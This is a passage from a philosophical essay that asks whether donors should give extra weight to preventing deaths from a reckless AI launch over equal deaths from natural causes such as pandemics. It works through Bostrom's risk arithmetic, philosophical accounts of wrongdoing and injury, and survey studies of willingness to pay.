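Whether this applies to AI depends on the size of the benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the strongest case that the benefit would be very large. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

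Suppose launching such a system carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years' worth of deaths at today's rate. This suggests that a technology that ended most other causes of death might be worth a risk this large.

Bostrom measures the tradeoff in years of life. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If mortality fell permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that everyone dies at once. This is true for any x below about 97%.

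The result does not depend on such an extraordinary lifespan. At a risk of 10%, the survivors' life expectancy has to exceed only 40 divided by 0.9, or 44.4 years. The same formula gives the break-even risk for other benefits:

| Survivors' remaining life expectancy | Risk below which the gamble pays |
|---|---|
| 42 years | 5% |
| 44.4 years | 10% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

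Better health or greater wealth could have the same effect without lengthening life. If life after the launch were twice as good, launching would be worth a risk of up to 50%.

On these figures, a modest extra weight would also achieve little. At a risk of 10%, each person loses an average of four expected years, a tenth of 40. If AI adds 20 years to the lives of those who survive, each person gains an average of 18. For wrongfulness to reverse the verdict, the four lost years would have to count for more than 18, so k would have to exceed 3.5. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, it would have to exceed 305. A k of 0.1 changes the verdict only when the benefit to survivors is between about 4.4 and 4.9 years. A bystander who opposes a hugely beneficial gamble because it is wrong therefore needs a justification other than a modest Wrong-Preventing Principle, perhaps Ferzan's point about entitlements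 or Lohmar's weakened reasons.

### Why a worthwhile gamble may still not be the best one

Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when the system is safer. An optimific act has to be at least as good as every alternative, including that one. In the simplest of Bostrom's models that include waiting, people go on dying at today's rate while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the best time to launch, by Bostrom's formula, is after about 19 months, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,302 years, compared with 1,260 for an immediate launch. Launching immediately is a gamble that is better than never launching, but it is not optimific, because it gives up 42 expected years per person.

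The conclusion depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by less than about 20% a year, then under the same formula it is better to launch a 10% gamble at once, because the deaths during the delay outweigh the added safety. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or into the military.

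A larger omission is future generations. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the rest for later work. Counting future people makes extinction far worse, while a delay of a few decades would harm them comparatively little. In 2003, he showed that if future people are counted, even very long delays could in theory be best, provided they made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The same model implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks. So a 10% gamble may look excellent to the people alive when a company takes it but still be bad for humanity.

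Even among existing people, a gamble that is good on average can be bad for some. If AI added five years to every survivor's life, again with a 10% risk of killing everyone, the average person's expected remaining years would rise from 40 to 40.5. Someone of 75 might go from ten expected years to 13.5, but someone of 20 might fall from 60 to 58.5. The average rises only because the old gain more than the young lose. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts, and argues that giving priority to people who are sick or poor would favour an earlier launch. But the young are then in something like the hiker's position, since they bear a risk that is bad for them so that others can benefit. If lifespans rose to 1,400 years, nearly everyone would gain, and the comparison with the hiker would be weaker. Even then, most of humanity has not agreed to the gamble, whereas a heart patient normally agrees to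 the operation.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly favouring speed, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would cite the calculation in support of acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one part of a more complex view. Bostrom likewise declines to endorse any particular policy in the paper. His arithmetic is a good answer to those who treat the present as safe and think it obviously irrational to accept any substantial risk of extinction. It does not show that any company's actual plan is the best available. Showing that would require estimates of the risk, the benefits and the pace of safety research that nobody can make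 with confidence.

A grant to block an AI launch could face Mogensen's problem because it would give up the benefits along with the danger, but a donor could avoid that problem by funding work that makes the system safer without delaying it. If survivors can expect 1,400 years, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% adds 14 expected years to the average life. Without any such benefit, the same cut adds less than five months. The more a donor expects AI to benefit people, the more valuable this safety work becomes, whether or not creating the risk is wrong.

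If taking the gamble never produces the best results, because waiting is better, the benefits are small, or future generations count heavily, then a donor who pays to stop it both prevents a wrong and gets the best results. In that case, Mogensen's argument doesn't justify standing by, since the expected harm is already a reason to intervene. The donor still has to compare that harm with the harm a pandemic would do, and Footbridge* doesn't show whether the developers' wrongdoing should decide the choice in favor of stopping the gamble.

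## When the harms are equal, does wrongdoing add a reason to prevent them?

The wrongs in Transplant and Footbridge* save more people than they kill, unlike an AI catastrophe. Cases with two equal harms, only one of which comes from wrongdoing, are more useful to the donor.

### An arm, or an arm and a finger

In a choice Segev calls Wrongdoing/Misfortune, a bystander can either stop someone from seriously harming a person for no good reason or protect someone else from an identical harm that nobody is causing, but not both. Since the harms match, they give her equally strong reasons. If she should still favour the first victim, it must be because the act is wrong. Segev thinks opinion is divided on whether she should.

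Segev then makes the accident slightly worse. The wrongdoer's victim will still lose an arm, but the accident's victim will lose an arm and a finger. Segev thinks the bystander should now prevent the accident. He takes this to confirm that we have no firm intuition in favour of stopping the wrongdoing itself, or at least none that supports a strong reason to do so.

The example sets an upper limit on k. Suppose losing an arm has a weight of 1 and losing the extra finger adds f. Stopping the wrongdoer then has a weight of 1 + k and preventing the accident a weight of 1 + f, so if preventing the accident takes priority, k must be smaller than f. If losing a finger is a twentieth as bad as losing an arm, k is below 0.05. But the finger comes off the victim's only remaining hand. If that makes losing it a fifth as bad as losing the arm, Segev's verdict is compatible with any k below 0.2. His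 example is therefore good evidence against a k of 1, though poor evidence against one of 0.1.

Deaths are easier to compare. Anyone who would rather save 101 people from an earthquake than 100 from a bomber must think k is below 0.01. Few of us feel confident about differences this small, so intuition can rule out large values of k but can hardly determine a small one.

It also matters whether the extra weight applies only to stopping the wrongful act, as when someone takes the poisoner's bottle, or also to preventing the harm it would cause, as when someone chains the well. Suppose the man in Tracks is on the line because a wrongdoer pushed him there earlier. Segev sees no more reason to rescue him than if he had fallen. But if the extra weight applied only to stopping the act, a rescuer who couldn't tell whether the push was over would have to find out before she knew how strong her reason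 was, and Segev doesn't find it obvious that the timing matters. If only stopping the act counts, a grant for defences against an AI system that has already escaped gets no extra weight.

### Does a wrong make the world worse?

The simplest argument for giving extra weight to preventing wrongful harms is that wrongdoing is bad in itself. Suppose the same number of people die at the same ages in two worlds, but a poisoner kills them in one and a virus kills them in the other. If murders are bad over and above the deaths, everyone, including bystanders, has an agent-neutral reason to prefer the world with the virus.

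The obvious reply is that the victims in both worlds lose the same thing. Suppose a woman will be shot dead at 40 when she could otherwise have lived to 80. Her only way to avoid the gunman leads to her dying at 39, just as suddenly, of a burst blood vessel. She would then lose 41 years instead of 40. Choosing this makes sense only if being killed by a person makes her death at least a fortieth worse (a k of 0.025). It is hard to see why she would give up the year. If she doesn't value avoiding murder that much, a bystander who acts for her sake has no reason to value it more.

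The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. His best-known example is an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints, which seems bad in one respect even if it is worse for nobody. If Temkin is right, the woman's preference doesn't settle the matter, because a murder could make the world worse without making her death worse for her.

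But that afterlife is bad because people don't get what they deserve, and someone who dies young of influenza deserves it no more than a murder victim does. Temkin's example allows for impersonal badness, but it doesn't show that murder involves more of it than disease. The extra badness would have to come from the murderer's act itself, and some wrong acts seem to add very little. In a case Segev calls Enemy, a man turns a trolley away from five people and towards one because he wants to kill the one. Some philosophers think this motive makes the act wrong. If someone else turned the trolley in his place, in order to save the five, the same person would die, and the only difference would be that nobody acted wrongly. According to Segev, the philosopher Victor Tadros thinks there is a weak reason to replace the man. Segev thinks the more common view is that there is no reason to stop him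 at all.

Counting wrongful acts raises another problem, because a company that launches a dangerous system performs only one or a few, however many people die. Suppose, generously, that preventing one wrongful act were worth as much as saving 100 lives. In a catastrophe that killed a billion people, this would add only one ten-millionth to the weight of each death. For k to make a difference in a catastrophe, the extra badness has to grow with the number of victims.

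### The injury beyond the harm

Seth Lazar's account in *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* meets this condition because it locates the wrong in what happens to each victim. On Lazar's definition, A injures B when A breaches a duty that B has a right to have A perform. An injury consists of a harm and a wrong. Lazar also calls the wrong disrespect, because by choosing to violate B's right, A treats B as less than an equal member of the moral community. The harm and the disrespect need different remedies, such as payment for a broken nose and an apology for the disrespect.

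On this view, the poisoner's victims and the virus's victims lose the same years of life, but the poisoner also disrespects the people he kills, which a virus cannot do. Lazar thinks we need to understand both the harm and the disrespect to decide how much effort to put into preventing injuries. If a billion people die because a company disregarded their rights, it has disrespected all of them, so the extra weight grows with the number of deaths.

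The degree of disrespect depends partly on which right the injurer violates. Attacking someone's body shows more disrespect than taking their parking space. A deliberate violation is also more disrespectful than a careless one, though the careless one still involves some disrespect. The amount of damage does not matter. If A punches two people, breaking one's nose and bruising the other's cheek, Lazar thinks A has disrespected them equally.

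AI developers do not want to kill anybody, so if they wrong people by endangering them, they are more like reckless drivers than poisoners. On Lazar's account, any k for AI deaths should therefore be lower than the k for murders. His point about damage also makes it risky to use the same k for deaths as for minor harms. Suppose a bruise has a weight of 1, a broken nose 10, and the disrespect in each punch 1. The disrespect then doubles the weight of the bruise but adds only a tenth to that of the broken nose.

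A deeper difficulty with using Lazar's theory in this way is that he, like Nozick, denies that rights violations are simply bad events to be minimised. His example is the film *Minority Report* (2002), in which the police prevent thousands of murders with the help of three people who foresee them. Someone murdered the mother of one of the three to obtain their services, and Lazar does not think the murders prevented make hers permissible. He also objects to putting disrespect on the same scale as ordinary benefits. If respecting someone's bodily integrity were worth 100 units and a moment's amusement 0.01, then amusing 10,001 people would justify an assault.

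Assigning a k to wrongful deaths treats violations in much the way Lazar objects to, because it gives each one an amount of badness and weighs that amount against deaths from disease. A defender can reply that a constraint rules out murdering the mother but does not stop a donor from counting violations as bad when comparing two permissible grants. This position is consistent, but the defender still needs a value for k. Lazar gives a reason to think that a murder victim suffers something that a disease victim does not, but no way to compare it with additional deaths.

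It is also unclear whether outsiders should be the ones to deal with disrespect. Lazar suggests that only A can repair the private wrong to B, because only A can reaffirm that B is A's equal. He also recognises a public wrong, because an injury violates a moral code that the whole community shares and, in a just society, symbolically injures everyone. This gives outsiders a stake. But a donor who let extra people die of influenza to spare the community a symbolic injury would be demanding a great sacrifice from those people.

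### What the people in danger can claim

Potential victims may have a special claim to protection against wrongdoers, which could explain the extra weight. Segev objected that a person's right to resist an attack does not automatically give other people a reason to help them resist. Anyone who defends this idea must also explain why people in danger from a wrongdoer have a stronger claim than people equally close to death from disease.

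When choosing whom to rescue, we normally presume that everyone counts equally. Eskens (2023), in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, describes this as giving each person in danger an equal chance of rescue unless their situations differ in a morally relevant way. Having wrongfully caused the dilemma may be one such difference. If a drunk driver has knocked a pedestrian into a river and driven in after him, a rescuer who can reach only one of them has a reason to choose the pedestrian because of what the driver did. But most people whom a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would kill have done nothing to cause it, so neither group has weakened its claim to rescue.

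Even a very small k can look unfair to someone with a natural disease. Suppose a rescuer can save either a man with a burst appendix or a man whom someone has just poisoned. If she tosses a coin, each has a 50% chance. If she gives wrongful deaths an extra weight of 0.001 and acts on it, the man with appendicitis has no chance, because of something done by a third person he has never met. A defender can answer that we often let small differences settle who gets help. For example, a doctor may treat the patient with slightly better prospects. But the patient she turns away had less to gain from treatment, while the man with appendicitis has just as much to gain as the poisoned man.

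A claim to protection from wrongdoers may also cover more people than its supporters intend. If a health minister lets a stock of vaccine spoil out of laziness, the people who then die of a natural disease are victims of wrongdoing too. Segev thinks the intuition that we have a reason to make someone stop a wrong, when they could but don't intend to, is less certain than the intuition that we have a reason to stop the wrong itself. But unless defenders of extra weight can justify counting dangerous acts and ignoring wrongful neglect, some of the deaths that a pandemic grant prevents deserve extra weight as well.

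### After the harm is done

Other philosophers defend helping victims of injustice before victims of bad luck when the harm has already happened. Duus-Otterström and Page (2023) examine four arguments for this priority in *Defeating Wrongdoing* and reject three.

One of the rejected arguments is that victims of injustice suffer more. Where this is true, the reason to help them is their suffering, not the injustice. Someone with a painful illness can suffer far more than someone whose wallet was stolen. Another argument is that helping victims of injustice first would discourage future injustice, but a thief who keeps the money has little reason to be deterred by a charity that compensates the victim. The third is that helping these victims first would be good for the perpetrators. This resembles the idea that we should stop wrongdoers for the sake of their moral records, and it is no easier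 to see why a stranger should spend money on that.

Duus-Otterström and Page accept the remaining argument, that giving these victims priority makes things better impersonally, whoever benefits, because it achieves corrective justice. They add that this reason can apply differently to people depending on their relation to the wrong, as with a thief who can return a wallet and a passer-by who could replace it. Other considerations can also outweigh the reason, they say, such as the amount of harm someone could relieve. If the passer-by could instead buy medicine for a sick child, the child's need might well come first.

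Corrective justice responds to a wrong that somebody has already committed, whereas both of the donor's grants aim to prevent deaths. A reason to correct wrongs might not imply a reason to prevent them, because some reasons arise only after an event. For example, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but this gives nobody a reason to bring about more promises or fewer. It may still seem odd to value repairing an injustice without also valuing its prevention, since an injustice that never happens needs no repair. So Duus-Otterström and Page's conclusion offers some encouragement, but no direct support, to those who would give extra weight to preventing wrongs.

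The wrongdoer's own duty to put things right is a separate question. In *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification over Aid?*, Thomas Douglas (2010) imagines Anne, a reckless cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian called Ben just as a gust of wind knocks down another, Claire. Ben and Claire have similar injuries, and Anne can help only one of them. Many people think she should help Ben. That would be rectification, because she would be making up for harm she had wrongfully caused, whereas helping Claire would be aid.

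Douglas assumes, with some doubts, that individuals should normally put rectification first. But someone who has slightly damaged a billionaire's yacht and then sees a child drowning in the marina should save the child, even if that means not paying for the damage. Douglas mainly asks whether institutions should also put rectification first, and he gives an example of how unfair this could be. Smith has recurrent headaches because racist laws once forced him to live on poisoned land. Jones, who belongs to the same minority, has the same headaches because of an inherited mutation. Both receive partial treatment until the government decides to put victims of institutional wrongs first. Smith then gets a cure, while Jones loses his treatment altogether because of something he could not control.

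One answer is that Smith has a special claim because the state violated his rights. Douglas replies that this doesn't explain why a rights violation should create a special claim when a natural misfortune does not. He also doubts that deterrence can justify the priority. Suppose a rule required anyone who wrongfully harmed a person either to compensate that person or to give equally costly help to someone else in a similar condition. Wrongdoers would face the same burden as if they had to compensate their own victims, so the rule would deter them just as well without putting those victims first.

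Neither Anne nor the government is a bystander, whatever the right answer is for them. If Anne came across someone injured by another cyclist, helping that person would be what Douglas calls aid, just as helping Claire would be. A donor who has wronged no one in danger from AI or pandemics is therefore choosing between two kinds of aid. Even a government that owes more to people it has wronged might owe them the extra only after everyone has what they need to live. On that view, the cause of someone's need would not matter when their life was at stake.

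### Side effects of stopping a wrongdoer

Some reasons to give priority to stopping wrongdoers are instrumental. They concern the other effects of stopping a wrong or failing to, and don't depend on wrongness being bad in itself. For example, crime often causes more anxiety than misfortune, which might justify spending more to prevent it. Segev suspects that such reasons explain part of our intuition about equal harms.

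Lazar describes several ways an injury to one person can harm the rest of society. Others may live in fear, and may find it harder to make plans because they can no longer rely on what they had a right to expect. Some may follow the injurer's example. These effects are larger when more people hear of the injury and when the society's institutions are less stable.

For AI, the bad example set by wrongdoing may matter most. If one company profits from launching a dangerous system, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Stopping the first launch protects the norm against gambling with other people's lives and may deter later attempts, whereas stopping a virus does neither. But work on AI does not always deter recklessness. If outsiders reliably pay for defences against dangerous systems, companies may have less reason to be careful. Deterrence therefore favours some AI grants over other AI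 grants and over work on pandemics.

Fear is a weaker reason to prefer the AI grant, because natural pandemics also frighten people and upset their plans. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to fear the next one, so only the effects beforehand, such as anxiety about the danger, would count.

A wrongdoer may also act again. A bystander who stops a murderer before his first killing may also save his later victims. A company whose first dangerous system does no harm may go on to build another. If it launches ten systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Blocking one launch removes only a small part of this danger, while changing how the company decides to launch systems could remove most of it. But natural threats recur as well. Malaria kills people every year, and a laboratory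 that learns to make vaccines quickly can use the method in several outbreaks.

Side effects like these can be large, but they belong in the estimate of how much good each grant does. If protecting a norm saves lives, a donor should count those lives in that estimate. Raising k for the same reason would count them twice.

### How large would k have to be?

Suppose that work on natural harms averts a deaths per million dollars and work on AI averts b. If only the AI deaths are wrongful, the AI work does more to satisfy the donor's reasons when

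b(1 + k) > a,

or equivalently when k > a/b − 1. If a is 100 and b is 80, k must exceed 0.25. The table gives the result for other values of b, with a still at 100.

| Deaths averted by AI work (b) | Extra weight needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 95 | 0.053 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 99 |

When b is more than 100, the AI work is the better choice even if k is zero. Side effects can move a grant from one row to another. If AI work averts 80 deaths directly and another 15 by discouraging other companies, b is 95, and the k required to favor the AI work falls from 0.25 to 0.053.

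A donor who thinks k is about 0.1, which fits Segev's example if the finger matters enough, should choose the AI work only if it prevents at least 91 deaths for every 100 that the other work prevents. The donor would have to believe that one wrongful death is worse than ten natural ones to choose the AI work when it prevents only ten. Nothing in Segev, Lazar or Duus-Otterström and Page supports a figure that high. Such a figure would also bring back the objection in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* that valuing the prevention of wrongs lets too many people die.

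The calculation so far gives the extra weight to every AI death and to no natural one, but a donor may be unsure whether the developers are doing wrong. If k is 0.3 and b is 80, the AI work has a weight of 104 and narrowly wins. If the donor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI deaths would be wrongful, the average extra weight falls to 0.15, and the AI work loses with a weight of 92. It would also lose if all the AI deaths were wrongful but more than about 13 of the 100 natural deaths resulted from wrongful neglect, because those deaths would get the extra weight too.

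In practice, the estimates of a and b are likely to be much further apart than 100 and 80, or much less certain. Suppose an AI grant removes a fixed fraction of the risk of catastrophe. If a donor who puts that risk at 10% calculates that b is 80, a donor who puts it at 0.1% should calculate that b is 0.8. The first donor should favour the AI grant if k is above 0.25, and the second only if k is above 124. A disagreement about the risk can therefore matter far more than any plausible disagreement about the extra weight.

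Suppose a donor knows only that one kind of work is up to 1,000 times as effective as the other, but not which, and treats each tenfold range of the ratio a/b as equally likely. There are six such ranges, from a thousandth to a thousand. The extra weight changes the decision only if the ratio lies between 1 and 1 + k. The chance of this is about 1.6% if k is 0.25, 5% if k is 1, and 17% if k is 9.

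## Do people pay more to prevent deaths that humans cause?

Segev tests the extra weight of wrongdoing against intuitions about lost arms and fingers. Psychologists and economists have put similar questions to larger groups. They usually vary the cause of a harm and ask how much people would pay to prevent it. Someone who offers more when people are to blame may be giving wrongful harm extra weight, but they may also find such harm more frightening or think it more likely to happen again.

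### Seals in the Wadden Sea

Contingent valuation puts a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of a species, by asking people what they would pay for them. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) used this method in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asking people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. The study covered 16 issues and attributed the threats either to humans or to nature. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, though the effect was not large.

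Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP*, found the same pattern in the Netherlands and called it the "outrage effect". Two of these economists had already described the experiment in the Dutch magazine ESB, in *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?* ("How much is the seal worth to us?", 2002). They used a representative panel of more than 2,000 Dutch households. Respondents read about the seals of the Wadden Sea and then accepted or refused a single price, between 10 and 120 guilders, for protecting them from one of three threats: a virus, rising sea levels due to climate change, or drilling for oil and gas. Because the price varied, the researchers could estimate the average amount each group would pay. In these early results, people would pay 34 guilders more to protect the seals from climate change than from the virus,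 and 68 guilders more to protect them from drilling than from the virus.

Respondents paid the largest premium when the cause was gas drilling, which only a small group carries out and profits from. If they had paid more because they felt responsible themselves, the premium should have been largest for climate change, since almost everyone contributes to it. Bulte and colleagues found no support for the idea that moral responsibility matters. People seemed to be reacting to somebody else's conduct, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to bystanders.

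The premium is hard to turn into a value of k because k depends on how much people would pay to protect the seals from the virus. If they would pay 34 guilders, an extra 68 would triple the amount (a k of 2), but if they would pay 136, it would increase the amount by only half (a k of 0.5). People also offered about 40 guilders more when the question was purely hypothetical than when the researchers asked them to imagine really giving up the money or told them the survey might lead to higher taxes. This difference is larger than the premium for climate change.

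A companion study in the Netherlands, *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus?*, asked people how much compensation they would demand instead of how much they would pay. The cause of the environmental problem made no significant difference to their answers. The study may have missed a small effect, but if people thought a wrongful loss was much worse than a natural one, the difference should have appeared in answers to both kinds of question.

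### Terrorism, traffic and natural disasters

The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied human deaths without asking about money. In his 2009 study, 1,108 Americans chose between two policies that cost the same but saved different numbers of lives. One policy prevented deaths in traffic accidents, and the other prevented deaths from terrorism or, in a separate set of choices, from natural disasters (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010, *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*). This is called a risk-risk method because people trade one risk against another. If someone is indifferent between preventing 100 traffic deaths and preventing 200 deaths from natural disasters, each traffic death counts twice as much for that person as each disaster death.

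Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi Looks at Values Assigned to Fatalities*. If the wrongfulness of terrorism explained the whole difference, k would be nearly 1, far above any value consistent with Segev's verdict about the finger.

But respondents valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as preventing a terrorism death. Some drivers who kill people are drunk or reckless, but others make an innocent mistake, and hardly any mean to kill. Suppose half of all traffic deaths involved wrongdoing as serious as a terrorist's, which is surely an overestimate. If a natural death had a weight of 1 and a terrorism death had a weight of 2 purely because of the wrongdoing, the average traffic death would have a weight of 1.5, but respondents gave it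 about 2. Something other than wrongdoing can evidently double the value of preventing a death, so the doubling for terrorism is weak evidence that wrongdoing is responsible.

Someone who believes in extra weight can reply that respondents may value road safety partly for selfish reasons, since most Americans are much more likely to die on the road than in a terrorist attack. In earlier work on disasters, Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that people who think they are at higher risk are more likely to support government assistance. Self-interest might therefore double the value of preventing traffic deaths, while wrongfulness doubles the value of preventing terrorism deaths. Viscusi did find that even people at little risk from terrorism valued preventing it much more highly than preventing natural disasters. The reply is therefore possible, but the survey doesn't favor wrongfulness over other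 explanations of the terrorism result, such as fear.

Respondents may also have placed an unusually low value on preventing deaths from natural disasters. Viscusi suggests that the public has limited sympathy for disaster victims because it perceives moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they know that insurance will cover their losses. Respondents who thought this way may have placed less value on saving people who build houses on hurricane coasts. That attitude wouldn't apply to a pandemic, since hardly anyone chooses to be exposed to a new virus. Viscusi also began the terrorism questions by reminding people how many had died in the September 11 attacks, and Robinson and colleagues doubt whether a broader description of terrorism would have produced the same answers.

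### Why some victims of human wrongdoing receive less

In contrast, four British studies in *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011) found that people were more willing to help victims of natural disasters than victims of disasters that humans had caused.

In the first study, 76 relatives of prospective students at university open days read about a storm that had flooded an imaginary island. Half read that the dams were well built but the storm was exceptionally strong. The others read that the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for building them. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to donate was 5.31 when the cause was natural and 4.55 when the officials were at fault. In the second study, the researchers asked 219 students about one of two real disasters, the 2004 Asian tsunami or the violence in Darfur. The students were again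 more willing to help when the cause seemed natural.

In the third study, 115 students read about a famine caused by either drought or armed conflict, then received £3 in coins and could give any of it to the victims. Students who read about the conflict blamed the victims more and thought they were doing less to help themselves, and students who held these beliefs more strongly tended to give less. In the last study, 196 students read about villagers whose homes rebels had destroyed. Students gave an average of about £1.40 of their £3 when the article said the villagers had supported another militia, and about £1.74 when it said the villagers were impartial.

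Zagefka and colleagues explain this by people's wish to believe that the world is just. Innocent suffering threatens that belief, so people look for ways in which the victims brought it on themselves, and they can find more of these when a disaster has a human cause. For example, islanders hit by a flood can hardly have caused the storm, but they may have voted for the corrupt officials.

The outrage effect and this reluctance to give can both be real, because preventing a harm is different from relieving it. A donor who pays to strengthen the dams before the storm protects the islanders and partly undoes the theft. After the flood, the donor can no longer thwart the thieves and thinks about the victims instead. The donor may also reasonably fear that the same officials will steal the aid. So anger at a wrongdoer can encourage spending on prevention even while suspicion of the victims discourages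 spending on relief.

People can also donate to retaliate. *Retributive Philanthropy* examines 108,012 donations to a campaign on GiveSendGo, a fundraising site that many supporters turned to after its rival GoFundMe froze a campaign. About 6% of the donors' comments expressed moral outrage, and outraged comments that mentioned the freeze often called for shaming or punishing the government. Such donors may care more about defeating an opponent than about the number of people they help.

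Timing can't explain everything, since the 1993 study by Kahneman and colleagues covered remedies as well as prevention. Whether people can blame the victims may matter just as much. Seals aren't to blame for a gas well, and *Empathy for wildlife* cites evidence that human-caused harm to wild animals increases donations. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe are just as blameless, though potential donors could still blame them for using the companies' products.

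### Dread, control and the appeal of nature

A terrorist attack differs from a hurricane in several ways besides being wrong. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed that people are especially keen to regulate hazards they dread. He used "dread" to mean a mixture of fear, lack of control, potential for catastrophe and unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Only the unfairness has much to do with wrongdoing. Viscusi likewise cites dread and people's lack of choice about facing the risk to explain why terrorism seems urgent.

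A British study found no sign that people put an especially high value on preventing murder, as they should if wrongdoing were the main influence. In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) asked 145 people to compare different ways of dying. Robinson and colleagues report that preventing a death by murder was worth at most 1.9 times as much as preventing a pedestrian's death in an accident. Drowning and fires at home were in the same range. The figure was 5.8 for fires in public places and 8.7 for rail accidents, but Robinson and colleagues suspect that the highest figures come from people who misunderstood how small the risks were, so they shouldn't be taken literally.

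Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how people value different risks. They concluded that the public may value preventing terrorism deaths more highly than preventing the deaths that economists usually study, "perhaps by a factor of two at most". Uncertainty alone could explain part of that difference, because in three of the studies people generally put a higher value on avoiding a risk when its probability was less clear, also by a factor of two or less. Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously, so people might pay extra to reduce it even if they thought the developers were blameless.

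Many people also prefer natural things to artificial ones, even when both are harmful. Someone may dread a burn from a power line more than an equally severe burn from lightning, though nobody is at fault in either case. This preference makes almost every comparison between human and natural causes hard to interpret, because wrongful harms are usually artificial too. Mogensen's example of a machine that pushes the hiker, with nobody to blame, separates artificiality from wrongdoing, but surveys about drilling or terrorism don't.

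Respondents may also expect a human threat to return. Someone who pays to oppose drilling in the Wadden Sea this year may hope to discourage drilling elsewhere next year, and so protect more seals than the question mentions. Unless a survey makes clear that the threat will not recur, we can't tell from the answers how much of the extra payment is due to the wrong itself.

### What a study of AI would have to do

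No study published since 2023 appears to have asked people to choose between preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing an equally likely and equally deadly natural one. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of wrongdoing, because AI is also new, artificial and, to many people, frightening. A better experiment would compare a natural disaster with several versions of an AI disaster. In one version, the developers would take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of the system, while in another they would ignore their own engineers' warnings to beat a rival to market. The number of deaths, the probability and the chance of a repeat would be the same for every disaster. If people paid more to prevent the reckless version than the careful one, the difference would be a much better estimate of k than the studies of seals or terrorism provide. A difference between the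 careful version and the natural disaster would show only that people find AI more worrying than nature.

Polls that find widespread concern about AI cannot replace such an experiment, because we can't infer k, the number of deaths from disease a person would accept to prevent one death from AI, from concern alone. A person who thinks AI is ten times as likely as a pandemic to kill them has good reason to worry more about AI, even if they think a death is equally bad whatever its cause. Other people may be worried about their jobs. Concern about AI is also distinct from disapproval of its developers. Marcus, for example, doubts the danger of extinction but still condemns the developers.

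Answers about very unlikely disasters are unreliable in another way. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may put nearly the same value on eliminating two risks of the same dreadful outcome even when one is 20 times as likely as the other. Someone who focuses on extinction itself could offer the same amount to remove a 1% risk and a 20% risk, so the offer would be a poor guide to how much they value preventing each expected death.

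### Moral evidence, bias or public preference?

Even a well-designed survey would not settle what a donor should learn from it. Philosophers often treat widely shared intuitions as evidence about morality, and the outrage effect might show that ordinary people agree with those who think wrongdoing matters. But Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that people who name a sum in a survey are mainly expressing how strongly they feel. In one study they cite, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. The number of birds hardly affected the answers, probably because people were responding to the image of a single dying bird.

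Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, compare these answers to charitable contributions. A car buyer wants to know exactly what they will get for the price, but a donor often needs to know only that the problem is urgent and that somebody will do something about it. On this view, the extra 68 guilders reflect the Dutch respondents' dislike of the drilling, not a calculation of how much worse it is for a seal to die that way.

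Outrage can also be insensitive to the size of a harm. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe experiments in which people judged companies whose products had injured someone. People rated a company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or severe, although they wanted to punish the company more when it was severe. If outrage adds $20 to someone's offer whether ten people or ten million are in danger, a donor can't treat it as a fixed percentage increase in the value of preventing each death.

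People also answer differently when they compare two causes side by side. In another experiment, 100 museum visitors rated how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to each of two causes, coral reefs and a cancer that affects old people. When shown first, the reefs averaged 3.54 and the cancer 2.84. When shown second, to visitors who had been told to consider both, the reefs averaged 3.24 and the cancer 4.18. The Dutch respondents each considered a single threat to the seals, and the virus might have seemed just as important as the drilling if they had seen the two together. A donor with two applications compares them, so Viscusi's method is closer to the donor's situation.

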